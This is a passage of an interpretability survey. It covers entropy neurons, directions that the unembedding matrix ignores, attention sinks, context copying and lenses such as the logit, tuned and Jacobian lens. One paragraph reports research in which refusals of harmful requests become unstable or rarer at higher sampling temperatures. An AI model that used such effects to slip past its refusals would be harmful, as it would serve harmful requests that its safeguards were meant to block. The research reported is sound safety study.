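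The training that turns a language model into an assistant often changes its confidence. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in models before and after this training. They found largely the same entropy neurons in both versions, with similar weights, and concluded that these neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. That conclusion is too strong, because they compared only the weights, and the same neurons could fire more or less strongly after training.

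Baroni and colleagues also measured the error in direct logit attribution, a common method that estimates a component's contribution to the logits while holding the normalisation scale fixed. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small, the estimates were off by an average of 49% of the typical size of the true direct effect, which they measured by removing each head's output from the final state and normalising again. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero. The error arises because a head's output changes the length of the state, both along directions that W_U maps to the logits and along those it suppresses.

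### Null-space directions in sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for directions that matter to the model, including ones that don't belong to a single neuron. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal state from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has an activation that measures how much of its direction the state contains. Most latents are active on few tokens, but some, called dense latents, are active on a large share of them. Researchers have suspected that dense latents are by-products of the SAE's training.

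Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They scored each latent by how much of its encoder vector lies in the ten singular directions of W_U with the smallest singular values. The score was below 0.2 for 99.6% of latents. Three quarters of the remaining latents were dense, meaning they activate on a large share of tokens, and these made up 40% of all the dense latents in the SAE. This fits the idea that they help set the model's confidence, which is relevant at every position in a text.

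To test whether null-space latents affect the confidence of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues fixed the state's component along a latent's direction at a constant value. Some of these latents then changed the entropy far more than 50 randomly chosen latents did, one of them especially strongly. Freezing the RMSNorm scale made that latent's effect much smaller, as the account of entropy neurons predicts. Gemma 2 2B is newer than any model Stolfo and colleagues had tested, and this test did not start from neurons selected for their weights.

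Other null-space latents had almost no effect on entropy, so a direction can lie in the effective null space without regulating confidence. Their activations may vary too little to change the length of the state much. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of these latents carry signals for attention instead.

### When confidence changes the text

If a system always picks the top token, dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change the text. In such a system, if the model uses RMSNorm with no offset, changing the last layer's output along a direction that W_U ignores entirely doesn't change the text either, even if it doubles the entropy of the next-token distribution.

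This helps to interpret an experiment in *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave five models prompts that contradict a fact the model knows, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model may repeat the context ("Italy"), rely on its stored knowledge ("France"), or answer something else. They always took the model's most likely next token. They selected entropy neurons in the last layer by low logit variance and a large share of the output weights in the effective null space. They didn't require long output weight vectors, because in Llama-3-8B the neurons that met the other two criteria had relatively short ones.

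Setting these "entropy neurons" to their average activations changed which of the three kinds of answer the model gave on only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts. This effect was larger than that of 99% of random sets of neurons in Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, 98% in GPT-2, and 91–93% in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, a pure change of scale could not have produced any of the changed answers. Some of the neurons' output must therefore have reached the logits directly, so the neurons are not perfectly neutral between tokens.

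Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons restrain copying from the context. They ablated these neurons in five models. In four of them, 2% to 6% of the prompts that had produced neither the stored answer nor the context's answer switched to the context's answer, compared with less than 1% when random neurons were ablated. But there is little evidence that entropy neurons favour stored knowledge over the context, because switches from the stored answer to the context's answer were clearly more common than the random average only in Mistral-7B (2.2% against 0.6%), and in three models they were rarer.

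Most chat systems sample from the probabilities instead of always taking the top token, so confidence matters at every step. In the three-token example, the chance of picking something other than the top token rises from 17% at the state (3, 0, 0) to 32% at (3, 0, 4). Some systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. One common rule, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen p. With p = 0.8, only one token remains at (3, 0, 0), while two remain at (3, 0, 4). Changing the third coordinate therefore makes it possible to produce a second token, even though W_U multiplies that coordinate by zero.

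Experiments with temperature suggest how a change in the model's confidence could affect refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests, sampled five responses to each at several temperatures, and had another model label each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label varied between samples for 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. For the other three models, it varied for 13% to 23% of requests at temperature 1. Small numerical differences between runs and labelling errors cause part of the variation at temperature 0.

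The changes were mostly on borderline requests, especially for copyrighted text, and went in both directions. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, though Larsen suspects that this is because the responses were less coherent. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a more worrying pattern, in which the model becomes less likely at high temperatures to refuse requests that it would refuse if it always chose the most likely token.

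Both works greatly changed the temperature of every token. An entropy neuron changes it at some positions and usually by much less (GPT-2 Medium's average entropy changed by 3%, for example). If such a neuron affects refusals at all, it most likely does so on requests where refusing and answering already have similar probabilities. Changing one early token can matter there because the model continues from the token that was picked.

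A suppressed direction can change what the user sees, even without sampling, when a program outside the model, rather than the model itself, controls abstention. Suppose the program rejects any answer whose top token has a probability below 0.75. It accepts the answer at the state (3, 0, 0) and rejects it at (3, 0, 4), although the top token is the same.

A change of scale alone has less effect when the model chooses whether to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain, and took the top token as its choice. They built a steering vector from the difference between the model's internal states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding the vector made the model abstain less, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.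 Kumaran and colleagues attribute most of the effect to probability moving between the option to abstain and the four answers. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number could not have changed which option came first. But the researchers added their vector at a layer inside the network, so later layers could turn it into a preference for one option over another.

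## How later layers and attention use directions the output ignores

Later attention layers and MLPs have matrices of their own, which may respond strongly to a direction that W_U almost ignores.

### Paths through later blocks

Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector d to the state after layer l. To first order, the last state changes by J d, where J is the derivative of the last state with respect to the earlier one. With the scale of the final normalisation held fixed, the logits change by

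W_U J d

Each block adds its output to its input, so its derivative is the identity matrix I plus a matrix B_k, the derivative of the block's own output. By the chain rule,

J = (I + B_L) ⋯ (I + B_(l+2)) (I + B_(l+1))

Multiplying out the brackets gives

W_U J d = W_U d + Σ_k W_U B_k d + Σ_(k>m) W_U B_k B_m d + …

The first term is the direct readout, and every other term follows a path through one or more later blocks. If W_U d = 0, the first term is zero, but the others can still be nonzero. With ten blocks left, only one of the 1,024 terms is direct. After the last block no brackets remain, so J = I, and if W_U d = 0, then d can affect the output only through the normalisation scale.

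A small example shows how a later block can use a direction the output ignores. It uses the three-token model from the previous section, with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), but leaves out the normalisation and adds an MLP with a single neuron. The neuron's activation is the third coordinate minus 1, or zero if that is negative. The neuron adds three times its activation to the second coordinate.

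| State before the MLP | State after the MLP | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1, 0, −1 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| (1, 0, 2) | (1, 3, 2) | 1, 3, −4 | 12%, 88%, 0.1% |

W_U multiplies the third coordinate by zero, yet changing that coordinate from 0 to 2 before the MLP switches the top token. A small step from (1, 0, 0) would not switch it, because the neuron stays off until the third coordinate exceeds 1. J describes only small changes around one state, so J at (1, 0, 0) does not capture this effect. J also varies with the text, so the Jacobian lens uses an average.

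At (1, 0, 2), this model still ignores one direction, but it is no longer the third axis. Adding (0, −3, 1) lowers the second coordinate by 3 and raises the neuron's activation by 1, so the neuron adds 3 back to that coordinate. The logits stay at 1, 3 and −4, although applying W_U directly to that step would give a large change. In general, if J is invertible, as many independent directions satisfy W_U J d = 0 as satisfy W_U d = 0, but they are usually different. Real networks can also cancel a component. Ferrando and colleagues describe evidence from a small model in which several attention heads remove information that a first-layer head wrote.

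### Reaching later positions

Attention also carries the effect of a change to later positions. Adding d to the state h_j at an earlier position j changes that position's key and value, which are computed without W_U. The change in the key adds h_i · W_QK d to the score (before scaling) that a head at position i gives position j, and the change in the value adds W_OV d to the vector that the head copies from j.

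A head can turn a suppressed direction into a token direction through the value, as the neuron did. The suppressed direction can also affect the output through the key, without ever becoming a token direction. Suppose a head gives equal weight to two earlier positions, one holding "tea" and the other "gravel". If d raises the scaled score of the "tea" position by 2, that position's weight rises from 50% to 88%, and the head now copies mostly "tea". Here d affects where the head copies from, while ordinary token directions carry the content.

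For a direction that W_U ignores to be behaviourally inert, the later attention layers and MLPs must make no use of it either.

### The dark subspace after the last block

Most experiments on this question use the dark subspace, the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in W_U. Even after the last block, these directions matter more than one would expect from their singular values.

Xu tested this in ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. On each of 1,024 web texts, Xu replaced the dark component of the last state with its average over other texts, held the normalisation scale fixed, and compared the result with random changes of the same length. The dark changes moved the logits less than the random ones did, but on average they changed the probabilities and the loss several times as much.

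The weak direction in the earlier toy matrix, which separates "tea" from "coffee", illustrates the reason. Xu found that the two most likely tokens differ along the dark directions far more than two randomly chosen tokens do. Xu also replaced a text's dark component with one from another text, whose most likely token was the original text's second most likely token. In almost every model, this moved the odds towards that token more than random replacements did. However, the dark change affected the prediction more than the random one in only 47% to 68% of texts, depending on the model, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

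The dark component of the last state is also large. Kuleshova and colleagues measured it at 58% of the state's length in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 77% in Qwen3-8B, compared with about 22% for a random vector. It contributed 25% and 11% of the logit vector's length, respectively, so swapping dark components in the last four layers damaged both models' predictions on ordinary text. An experimenter has to intervene earlier to learn what later layers do with the dark subspace.

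### Attention sinks

Cancedda began with the idea that a model might keep long-range information in the dark subspace, where it would not interfere with predicting the next token. The weights of LLaMA2 made this plausible, since some heads and MLPs can write mostly into that subspace. But these components might instead have been useless, and training could have moved their output to where it did little harm.

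Cancedda sorted the singular directions of W_U from the largest singular value to the smallest and divided them into 20 bands, each holding 5% of the directions. Cancedda then built filters that keep the first k bands and delete the rest, applied them either to the output of one MLP or to the whole residual stream after one layer, and measured the negative log-likelihood (the loss) on 405 English prompts. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 3 stood out because the loss stayed high until the filter on its output kept the last band, which is the dark subspace.

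A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its weight somewhere. Most of it often goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. At that position in LLaMA2 13B, the layer-3 MLP writes a very long vector that is almost entirely dark. The vector stays there until the last few layers replace it with a prediction of the next token.

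Cancedda suggests that without the attention sink, heads copy content when they should not. In one test, Cancedda gave the model a prompt about flights to see grizzly bears and, right after layer 3, deleted everything in the darkest tenth of both the embedding and the unembedding. The model then produced stray letters and numbers. When a random tenth of the directions was deleted instead, the model wrote a sentence and then repeated it. When Cancedda deleted a tenth but kept the darkest 5%, the model wrote a fluent paragraph about grizzly bears.

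Later layers could in principle subtract the long vector much sooner. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) examines the related question of why a few coordinates of the residual stream, which are central to how models treat the first token, stay far larger than the rest through nearly the whole network. In four models with 135 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the matrices that compute queries, values and the MLPs' hidden layers respond unusually weakly to these coordinates. Because attention and MLP blocks barely read these values, they can't correct them, even though they keep writing to the same coordinates.

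By contrast, the matrices that compute keys are only slightly less sensitive to these coordinates than to others. This would be useful for an attention sink, because heads could use the key to attend to the position while copying little from it.

Cancedda then tested how much of the remaining spectrum the model needs when the attention sink is preserved, using filters that kept the dark subspace but removed the bands just above it. After layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, removing a quarter of all directions in this way raised the NLL from 2.47 to 2.74. That increase corresponds to a drop of about 24% in the geometric mean probability of the actual next token, so the model was making some use of what the filter removed.

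A filter deletes the dark component at every position, so it can't separate the first token's effect from that of the others. Cancedda therefore swapped the dark component between prompts instead, at the same layer and position. The first token is the same special marker in every prompt, and its state depends only on that token, so the swap leaves the sink intact. The swap didn't cause a jump in the loss, but filtering the first token alone did. Cancedda concluded that the main role of the dark subspace is to provide the sink.

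From about layer 13, some other tokens that received a lot of attention from later positions also had unusually large dark components, but their states had almost nothing in common with the first token's. Cancedda left open whether these tokens were additional sinks or had some other function.

### Copying from the context

Kuleshova and colleagues tested these other positions in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They left the first token's state unchanged throughout, so damage to the sink's own state could not have caused any effects they found.

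Their first test used 128 sequences, each made of 64 random tokens repeated once. A model can predict the second half only by finding the earlier copy. In each window of four consecutive layers, the researchers replaced every state's dark component with the one at the same position in another sequence, then rescaled the state to its original length. In Qwen3-8B, swaps in windows starting at layers 4 to 20 reduced copying accuracy almost to zero, a drop of up to 95%.

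The donor state came from the same position, so the swap preserved any information in the dark component that depended only on position. The lost information must have depended on the particular tokens, and a head needs that kind of information to find the earlier copy.

As a control, Kuleshova and colleagues swapped a band in the middle of W_U's spectrum. For each window, they widened this band until swapping it raised the NLL on Wikipedia text by as much as the dark swap did. These control swaps left copying in Qwen3-8B largely intact. The dark swaps reduced copying accuracy less in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than in Qwen3-8B, but still by more than the control swaps did.

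The second test used natural language. In two question sets, NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, each question comes with a passage containing a false answer, such as "Gyanendra of Nepal" for the actor who played Crocodile Dundee. Three other sets contain yes-or-no questions about cities, sports and celebrities, without passages. The researchers shuffled the dark components among the positions of each text in layers 20 to 23, again leaving the first token alone. They counted how often the model gave the target answer a higher average probability per token than the alternative. The target was the passage's answer in the first two sets and the true answer in the other three.

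| Questions | Qwen3-8B: unchanged | Control | Dark | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: unchanged | Control | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrity | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

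In Qwen3-8B, the contrast between dark and middle directions is large, even though the researchers shuffled 2,648 middle directions to match the general damage from shuffling 205 dark ones. Shuffling more dark directions in the same layers had a larger effect, reducing the NQ-Swap score to 0.76 for the darkest 32, 0.63 for the darkest 64 and 0.37 for the darkest 128. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows the same pattern much more weakly, and on ConflictQA the difference is only a few points.

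The comparison between context and stored knowledge is less clean than it looks in the table. The factual questions are short and have no passage, so there is less to shuffle, and answering yes or no doesn't require copying names. Still, the control shuffle damaged Qwen3-8B's answers to these questions, so shuffling can disrupt them.

The dark shuffle seems to have reduced the passage's effect on the model's answers without specifically favouring what the model had learned in training, so a score of 0.22 doesn't mean that the model returned to the truth. Kuleshova and colleagues also scored a plausible wrong answer that appeared neither in the passage nor in the model's memory. Under the shuffle, the NLL of this answer fell by almost exactly as much as that of the remembered answer.

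When Kuleshova and colleagues enlarged the dark component in layers 20 to 23 and shrank the rest of the state, both models followed the passage more often, and the reverse change made them follow it less. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain peaked at a modest intervention strength and declined beyond it. The researchers then used the component's size to build a detector of unsupported answers.

No one yet knows how the dark subspace supports copying. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that it influences where heads attend, as the label did in the "tea" and "gravel" example, but they have not traced the components involved.

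### What an average loss can hide

Cancedda's swap barely affected the loss, while those of Kuleshova and colleagues nearly abolished copying. Both results can hold because most words in ordinary text depend on grammar and nearby words, so an average over all of them can hide a severe failure on a few. If 2% of tokens require the model to copy something specific from earlier in the text, and a swap raises their NLL by 3 (dividing their probabilities by about 20), the average NLL rises by only 0.06.

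Kuleshova and colleagues' measurements show this. On four collections of ordinary text, dark swaps left the average NLL close to normal in most windows, and below that of a much smaller model from the same family. In some of these windows, Qwen3-8B could no longer copy.

Cancedda's prompts were also poorly suited to revealing a role in copying, because they averaged 33 tokens and so left little earlier text to copy. Cancedda swapped components after a single layer, whereas Kuleshova and colleagues swapped them in four consecutive layers, which gives the model less chance to rebuild what the swaps removed. Neither study ran the copying test on LLaMA2, so the models may also differ.

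Cancedda's conclusion is therefore reasonable for average loss in LLaMA2, but it does not extend to what the dark subspace does in general. In Qwen3-8B, at least, directions that W_U reads weakly are essential for using the context, and weaker evidence from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggests the same.

### What training does to ignored directions

If W_U ignores a direction, it may seem that training has no way to put anything useful there. The gradient of the loss, which tells the optimiser how to change the weights, starts at the logits. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, give its value at the state that enters W_U:

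W_Uᵀ (p − e_y)

Here p holds the predicted probabilities, and e_y has a 1 for the actual next token and zeros elsewhere. Along a direction v, this gradient has the component (W_U v) · (p − e_y), which is zero if W_U v = 0. At an earlier layer the component is

(W_U J v) · (p − e_y)

The product W_U J v is the same one that gives the effect of a small step along v on the logits. Gradients therefore reach a suppressed direction by the same routes that its effects take: later blocks and the normalisation scale and, once the losses at later positions are included, attention. (A separate debate concerns the logit error p − e_y itself, 95–99% of whose length does not pass back through W_U according to Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*. That lost part lies in the space of logits, and Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, disputes that losing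 it harms training.)

Training can create a feature only because it will be useful later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) demonstrates this with small transformers trained on artificial sequences. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. During the first half, knowing that the preceding token was "A" doesn't help the model predict the next token, but the model needs that information for the second half.

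When Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradients that flow from later losses back through keys and values, the models could not learn the task. They also identified weight sharing as a source of features with no immediate use. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position tends to appear at others where it doesn't.

A model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. Gradients from later positions and from shared weights gave a clear net push towards representing squares that did not affect the next legal move, but the next-move loss did not.

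In ordinary language models, the pressure from later positions may depend on model size. Wu, Morris and Levine (*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, 2024) compared normally trained models with models trained with the gradients from later positions blocked. At the scale of GPT-2, the blocked models performed almost as well, which suggests that the features they needed for the next token were mostly useful for later tokens too. The gap grew with scale and was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Neither of these works checked how strongly W_U reads the features concerned, so they show that the pressure exists, but not that the resulting features lie in the dark subspace.

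A direction that nothing uses should fade. Most training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless a gradient pushes back. If no text produces a component along v, the weights that read v get no gradient, and if nothing reads v, the weights that write along it get none. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) proves a simple case of this: with learning rate η and decay strength λ, the part of a weight matrix that reads unused directions shrinks after t steps by the factor

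(1 − ηλ)^t

With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, a component of the weights that receives no gradient shrinks to about 5% of its original size after 100,000 steps. So the large dark component in Qwen3-8B's states, which the unembedding ignores, would probably have shrunk if nothing used it.

The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because gradients are seldom exactly zero and optimisers don't follow only the current gradient. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues computed what one further training step would do to the outsized coordinates in their 1.28-billion-parameter model. Weight decay alone would shrink them, but the full step would enlarge them in every layer. Most of this growth came from the optimiser's stored averages of past gradients, and much less came from the new batch of text. A component can therefore be larger than its current usefulness justifies.

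Ruscio and Thompson compared where training changes the weights with the 50 directions that W_U reads most strongly. In Pythia 410M, the overlap between this subspace and the gradients arriving at the attention and MLP outputs peaked early, at step 1,000 of 143,000. It was then five times the level expected by chance, and it was much lower by the end of training. The share of the output weights in the subspace rose and fell on a similar schedule, dropping from a peak of 2.5 times chance to 1.3 times.

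The later training that turns a base model into an assistant makes few of its changes in the 50 directions that the unembedding matrix reads most strongly. Across 14 pairs of models before and after such training, these directions contained only 1.1 times the share expected by chance of the changes to matrices that write to the residual stream. In OLMo-2-1B, about half the variance of the gradients behind such changes was concentrated in just 50 of 2,048 directions, but these overlapped the most strongly read directions barely more than chance would predict.

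Changes to the query and key matrices were also only slightly concentrated in the directions that W_U reads strongly, at 1.1 times the share expected by chance. They were more concentrated in the 50 directions along which each layer's inputs vary most, at twice the share expected by chance. Training evidently adjusts attention to whatever the hidden states contain, whether or not W_U reads it well.

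Most directions outside the top 50 are not dark, so these results don't show that later training writes into the dark subspace specifically. Ruscio and Thompson tested the other end of the spectrum in a small experiment on Pythia 410M. They partly removed a chosen direction from everything that attention and MLPs write, then measured the log-probability of target words. Removing a direction built from the target words' own rows in W_U lowered it by about 4. Removing directions drawn from the 50 that W_U reads most weakly changed it by 0.04 to 0.15 on average, and by as much as 1.0 in single cases, while random directions of matched strength changed it by 0.02 to 0.03.

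## How alignment with the vocabulary changes from layer to layer

Training fits W_U to the state after the last block. An earlier state may represent the same word along a different direction, which doesn't affect the logits through W_U until later blocks have transformed it. Whether a middle-layer direction is vocabulary-aligned therefore depends on the map used from that layer to the vocabulary. Three maps are in common use, and they often give different words for the same state.

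### The two ends of the stream

The stream begins with a token's row in the embedding matrix. *Representational Capacity* found that this row is largely orthogonal to the same token's row in W_U when the embedding and unembedding matrices are separate. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) measured an average cosine similarity between the two rows of 0.012 in an OLMo-1B model with separate matrices and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. Rotating one matrix's rows to fit the other's as closely as possible raised the similarity to 0.44 in OLMo and 0.46 in Pythia. Tokens are therefore arranged in partly similar patterns in the two matrices, but along different directions of the stream.

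GPT-2, Gemma and the smaller Qwen3 models use a single tied matrix for both input and output. Lopardo and colleagues compared the tied matrix of one OLMo-1B model with the two separate matrices of another, and found that it was closer to the output matrix. After the best linear fit, its vectors had an average similarity of 0.72 to the output vectors and 0.53 to the input vectors. The likely cause is that the output side supplied about 70% of the gradient reaching the tied matrix in the first 1,000 training steps. Multiplying the input side's gradient by five moved the matrix slightly towards the input role and away from the output role, but each setting had only one training run.

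In a tied model, applying W_U to the first state tends to give the current token a high score, because a vector's dot product with itself is large. The next token is rarely the same as the current one, so tying does not make the first state a prediction of the next token.

### The logit lens

The simplest of the three maps is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's own last two steps to an earlier state:

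logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if all the remaining blocks added nothing. It keeps the direct term in the previous section's expansion of W_U J d and drops every path through a later block. This amounts to assuming that all layers use the same coordinates.

The assumption is reasonable near the end of the network but fails in earlier layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by percentage depth. On a prompt with the answer "red", the lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58.

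Like W_U, the logit lens is insensitive to the dark subspace, so its readouts reflect little of the dark components that Qwen3-8B needs for copying.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for the change of coordinates. It has a learned matrix A_l and a learned offset b_l for each layer:

tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Training adjusts the tuned lens's A_l and b_l to minimise the KL divergence between its prediction and the model's final output. The tuned lens predicts that output better than the other two maps at every depth of Sonnet 4.5.

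However, a map can predict the output well and still describe the current state poorly. Suppose two coordinates of a state, x and y, are always equal on real text, and later layers read only y. A map that uses x predicts the output as well as one that uses y, so training does not favour y. The tuned lens may therefore predict a word from a direction that the model never uses.

The tuned lens also tends to skip intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues found that it identifies early what type of token the answer will be, then outputs the most likely token of that type at every later layer. On the prompt with the answer "red", it output "red" from layer 38 onwards, although the model first had to identify Mars as the subject of the question.

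In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and removing its offset makes its readout nearly the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens in these layers because of the offset, which is the same for every input.

Tying seems to make early states harder to translate into outputs. Lopardo and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens. At the input layer, they measured a remaining KL divergence of about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits in the version with separate matrices, and the gap narrowed only gradually with depth. The two models were trained on different versions of the data, so tying may not account for all of the difference.

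### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own map, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, replaces the remaining layers with their average linear effect. It averages the derivative J from the previous section over prompts and positions, counting a state's effects at later positions t′ as well as at its own position t,

J̄_l = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_(L,t′)/∂h_(l,t)

and then applies the model's usual last steps:

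J-lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J̄_l h_l))

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text resembling the model's training data. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took the derivative of the state just before the last block, because including that block sometimes made the readouts noisier.

Each token has a J-lens vector at each layer, v = J̄_lᵀ u, where u is the token's row in W_U with the normalisation's learned weights multiplied in. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that v is the direction in which a small step raises the token's logit fastest on average.

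Averaging over later positions makes a real difference to the J-lens, because a model may represent "basketball" after "Michael Jordan" well before the word is a plausible next token. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, notes that J-lenses restricted to the current position only mildly outperform the logit lens in the systematic tests. When Gurnee and colleagues inspected the readouts by eye, though, they found these restricted lenses better than the logit lens in earlier layers.

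The previous section's toy model, in which a neuron adds to the second coordinate once the third exceeds 1, shows how the three maps differ. Suppose that one text in five produces the state (1, 0, 2) before the MLP and the rest produce (1, 0, 0). The derivative of the second coordinate with respect to the third is 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the J-lens uses the average, 0.6. At (1, 0, 2) the maps give:

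| Map | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 1 | 3 | −4 |
| Logit lens | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tuned lens | 1 | 3 | −4 |
| J-lens | 1 | 1.2 | −2.2 |

The logit lens misses the effect of the third coordinate entirely. The tuned lens can match the output exactly in an example this small. The J-lens ranks the right token first, but by a small margin. If the neuron were active in only one of every ten texts, the second token's score would be 0.6, and the J-lens would rank the first token higher.

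The J-lens therefore assumes that a direction has a roughly linear effect on later states, and a similar one in most contexts. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make the second condition precise. For a direction v of length 1,

‖J̄_l v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the change that a small step along v causes in the last state. The factor ρ_τ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how steady that change is across later positions, while ρ_c does the same across contexts. If a direction strongly raises a token's logit in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, ρ_c is zero and the J-lens gives the direction no weight, even though it has a large effect on every prompt.

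Ostrow and colleagues also show that an average Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians used to compute it. In four open models, the largest singular values of the average differed visibly from those of the Jacobians for individual contexts. As the theory predicted, though, the directions that the J-lens weighted most heavily in these models had larger and more consistent effects on new text than random directions did.

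The vocabulary also limits the J-lens, which has no vector for a concept whose name takes several tokens. "Photosynthesis", for example, can appear only as a fragment such as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant called the template lens for about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, they average the states that precede it in passages written to lead up to it, then compare that average with the averages for other words. The template lens recovers many longer words that the J-lens misses, but like the tuned lens it sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

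### The spider prompt

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives "spider", and the model goes on to answer "8". (Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changes the answer to "6", so the model uses something along that direction.)

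*J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the J-lens on a similar prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", in the 34-layer open model Gemma-3-4b. The table shows the results beside those for the Mars prompt in Sonnet 4.5, for which a tuned-lens readout is also available.

| Map | Spider prompt, Gemma-3-4b | Mars prompt, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | "been", "not" and "a" at first, "spider" and "legs" after layer 26, "eight" at layer 29 | fragments below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
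| Tuned lens | not run | "red" from layer 38 |
| J-lens | "spiders" from layer 21, in first place at layers 22–24, then "legs" and "claws" | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

On the spider prompt, a tuned lens would probably show the number of legs early and rank "spider" lower, as it did with "Mars". The logit lens does show "spider" in Gemma, but about five layers later than the J-lens.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses more broadly on six sets of prompts that each require a known intermediate step. The J-lens ranked that step higher than the other lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and word associations but substantial for the other four, which included arithmetic and rhyme. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing when the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

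### From noise to words to the next token

In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts fall into three bands by layer. Up to about layer 38, they are mostly noise. They rarely contain the next token, and their scores are distributed much like random scores.

From about layer 38 to layer 92, the top word in the readouts stays the same from one position to the next far more often than chance would predict, which suggests that it describes the passage or the task and not just the current token. In one experiment, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Halfway through "crookedly", the J-lens gave "orange" across a range of middle layers.

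In the last few layers, the readout changed to "edly", the rest of the word. After layer 92, all three lenses generally converge on the model's next token. Few blocks remain by then, so J̄_l is close to the identity and the J-lens is nearly the same as the logit lens.

The content also changes within the middle band. When Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

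In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, a token's J-lens vector is nearly orthogonal to the vector that the logit lens uses for the same token. Their cosine similarity then rises to about 0.7 over some 20 layers and approaches 1 at the end. A direction that promotes "spider" at layer 35 may therefore be nearly orthogonal to the "spider" row of W_U. Using the rows of W_U to judge whether an early direction is word-like would give the wrong answer for most words.

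These bands might reflect the lens rather than the model, since all the measurements rely on J̄_l. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't use it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a weighted mixture of two countries' embedding vectors and varied the weights. In the early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the weights changed. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Something in the model therefore changes at about that depth, but the test doesn't show that this change makes the readouts intelligible.

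### Why the J-space is defined by sparsity

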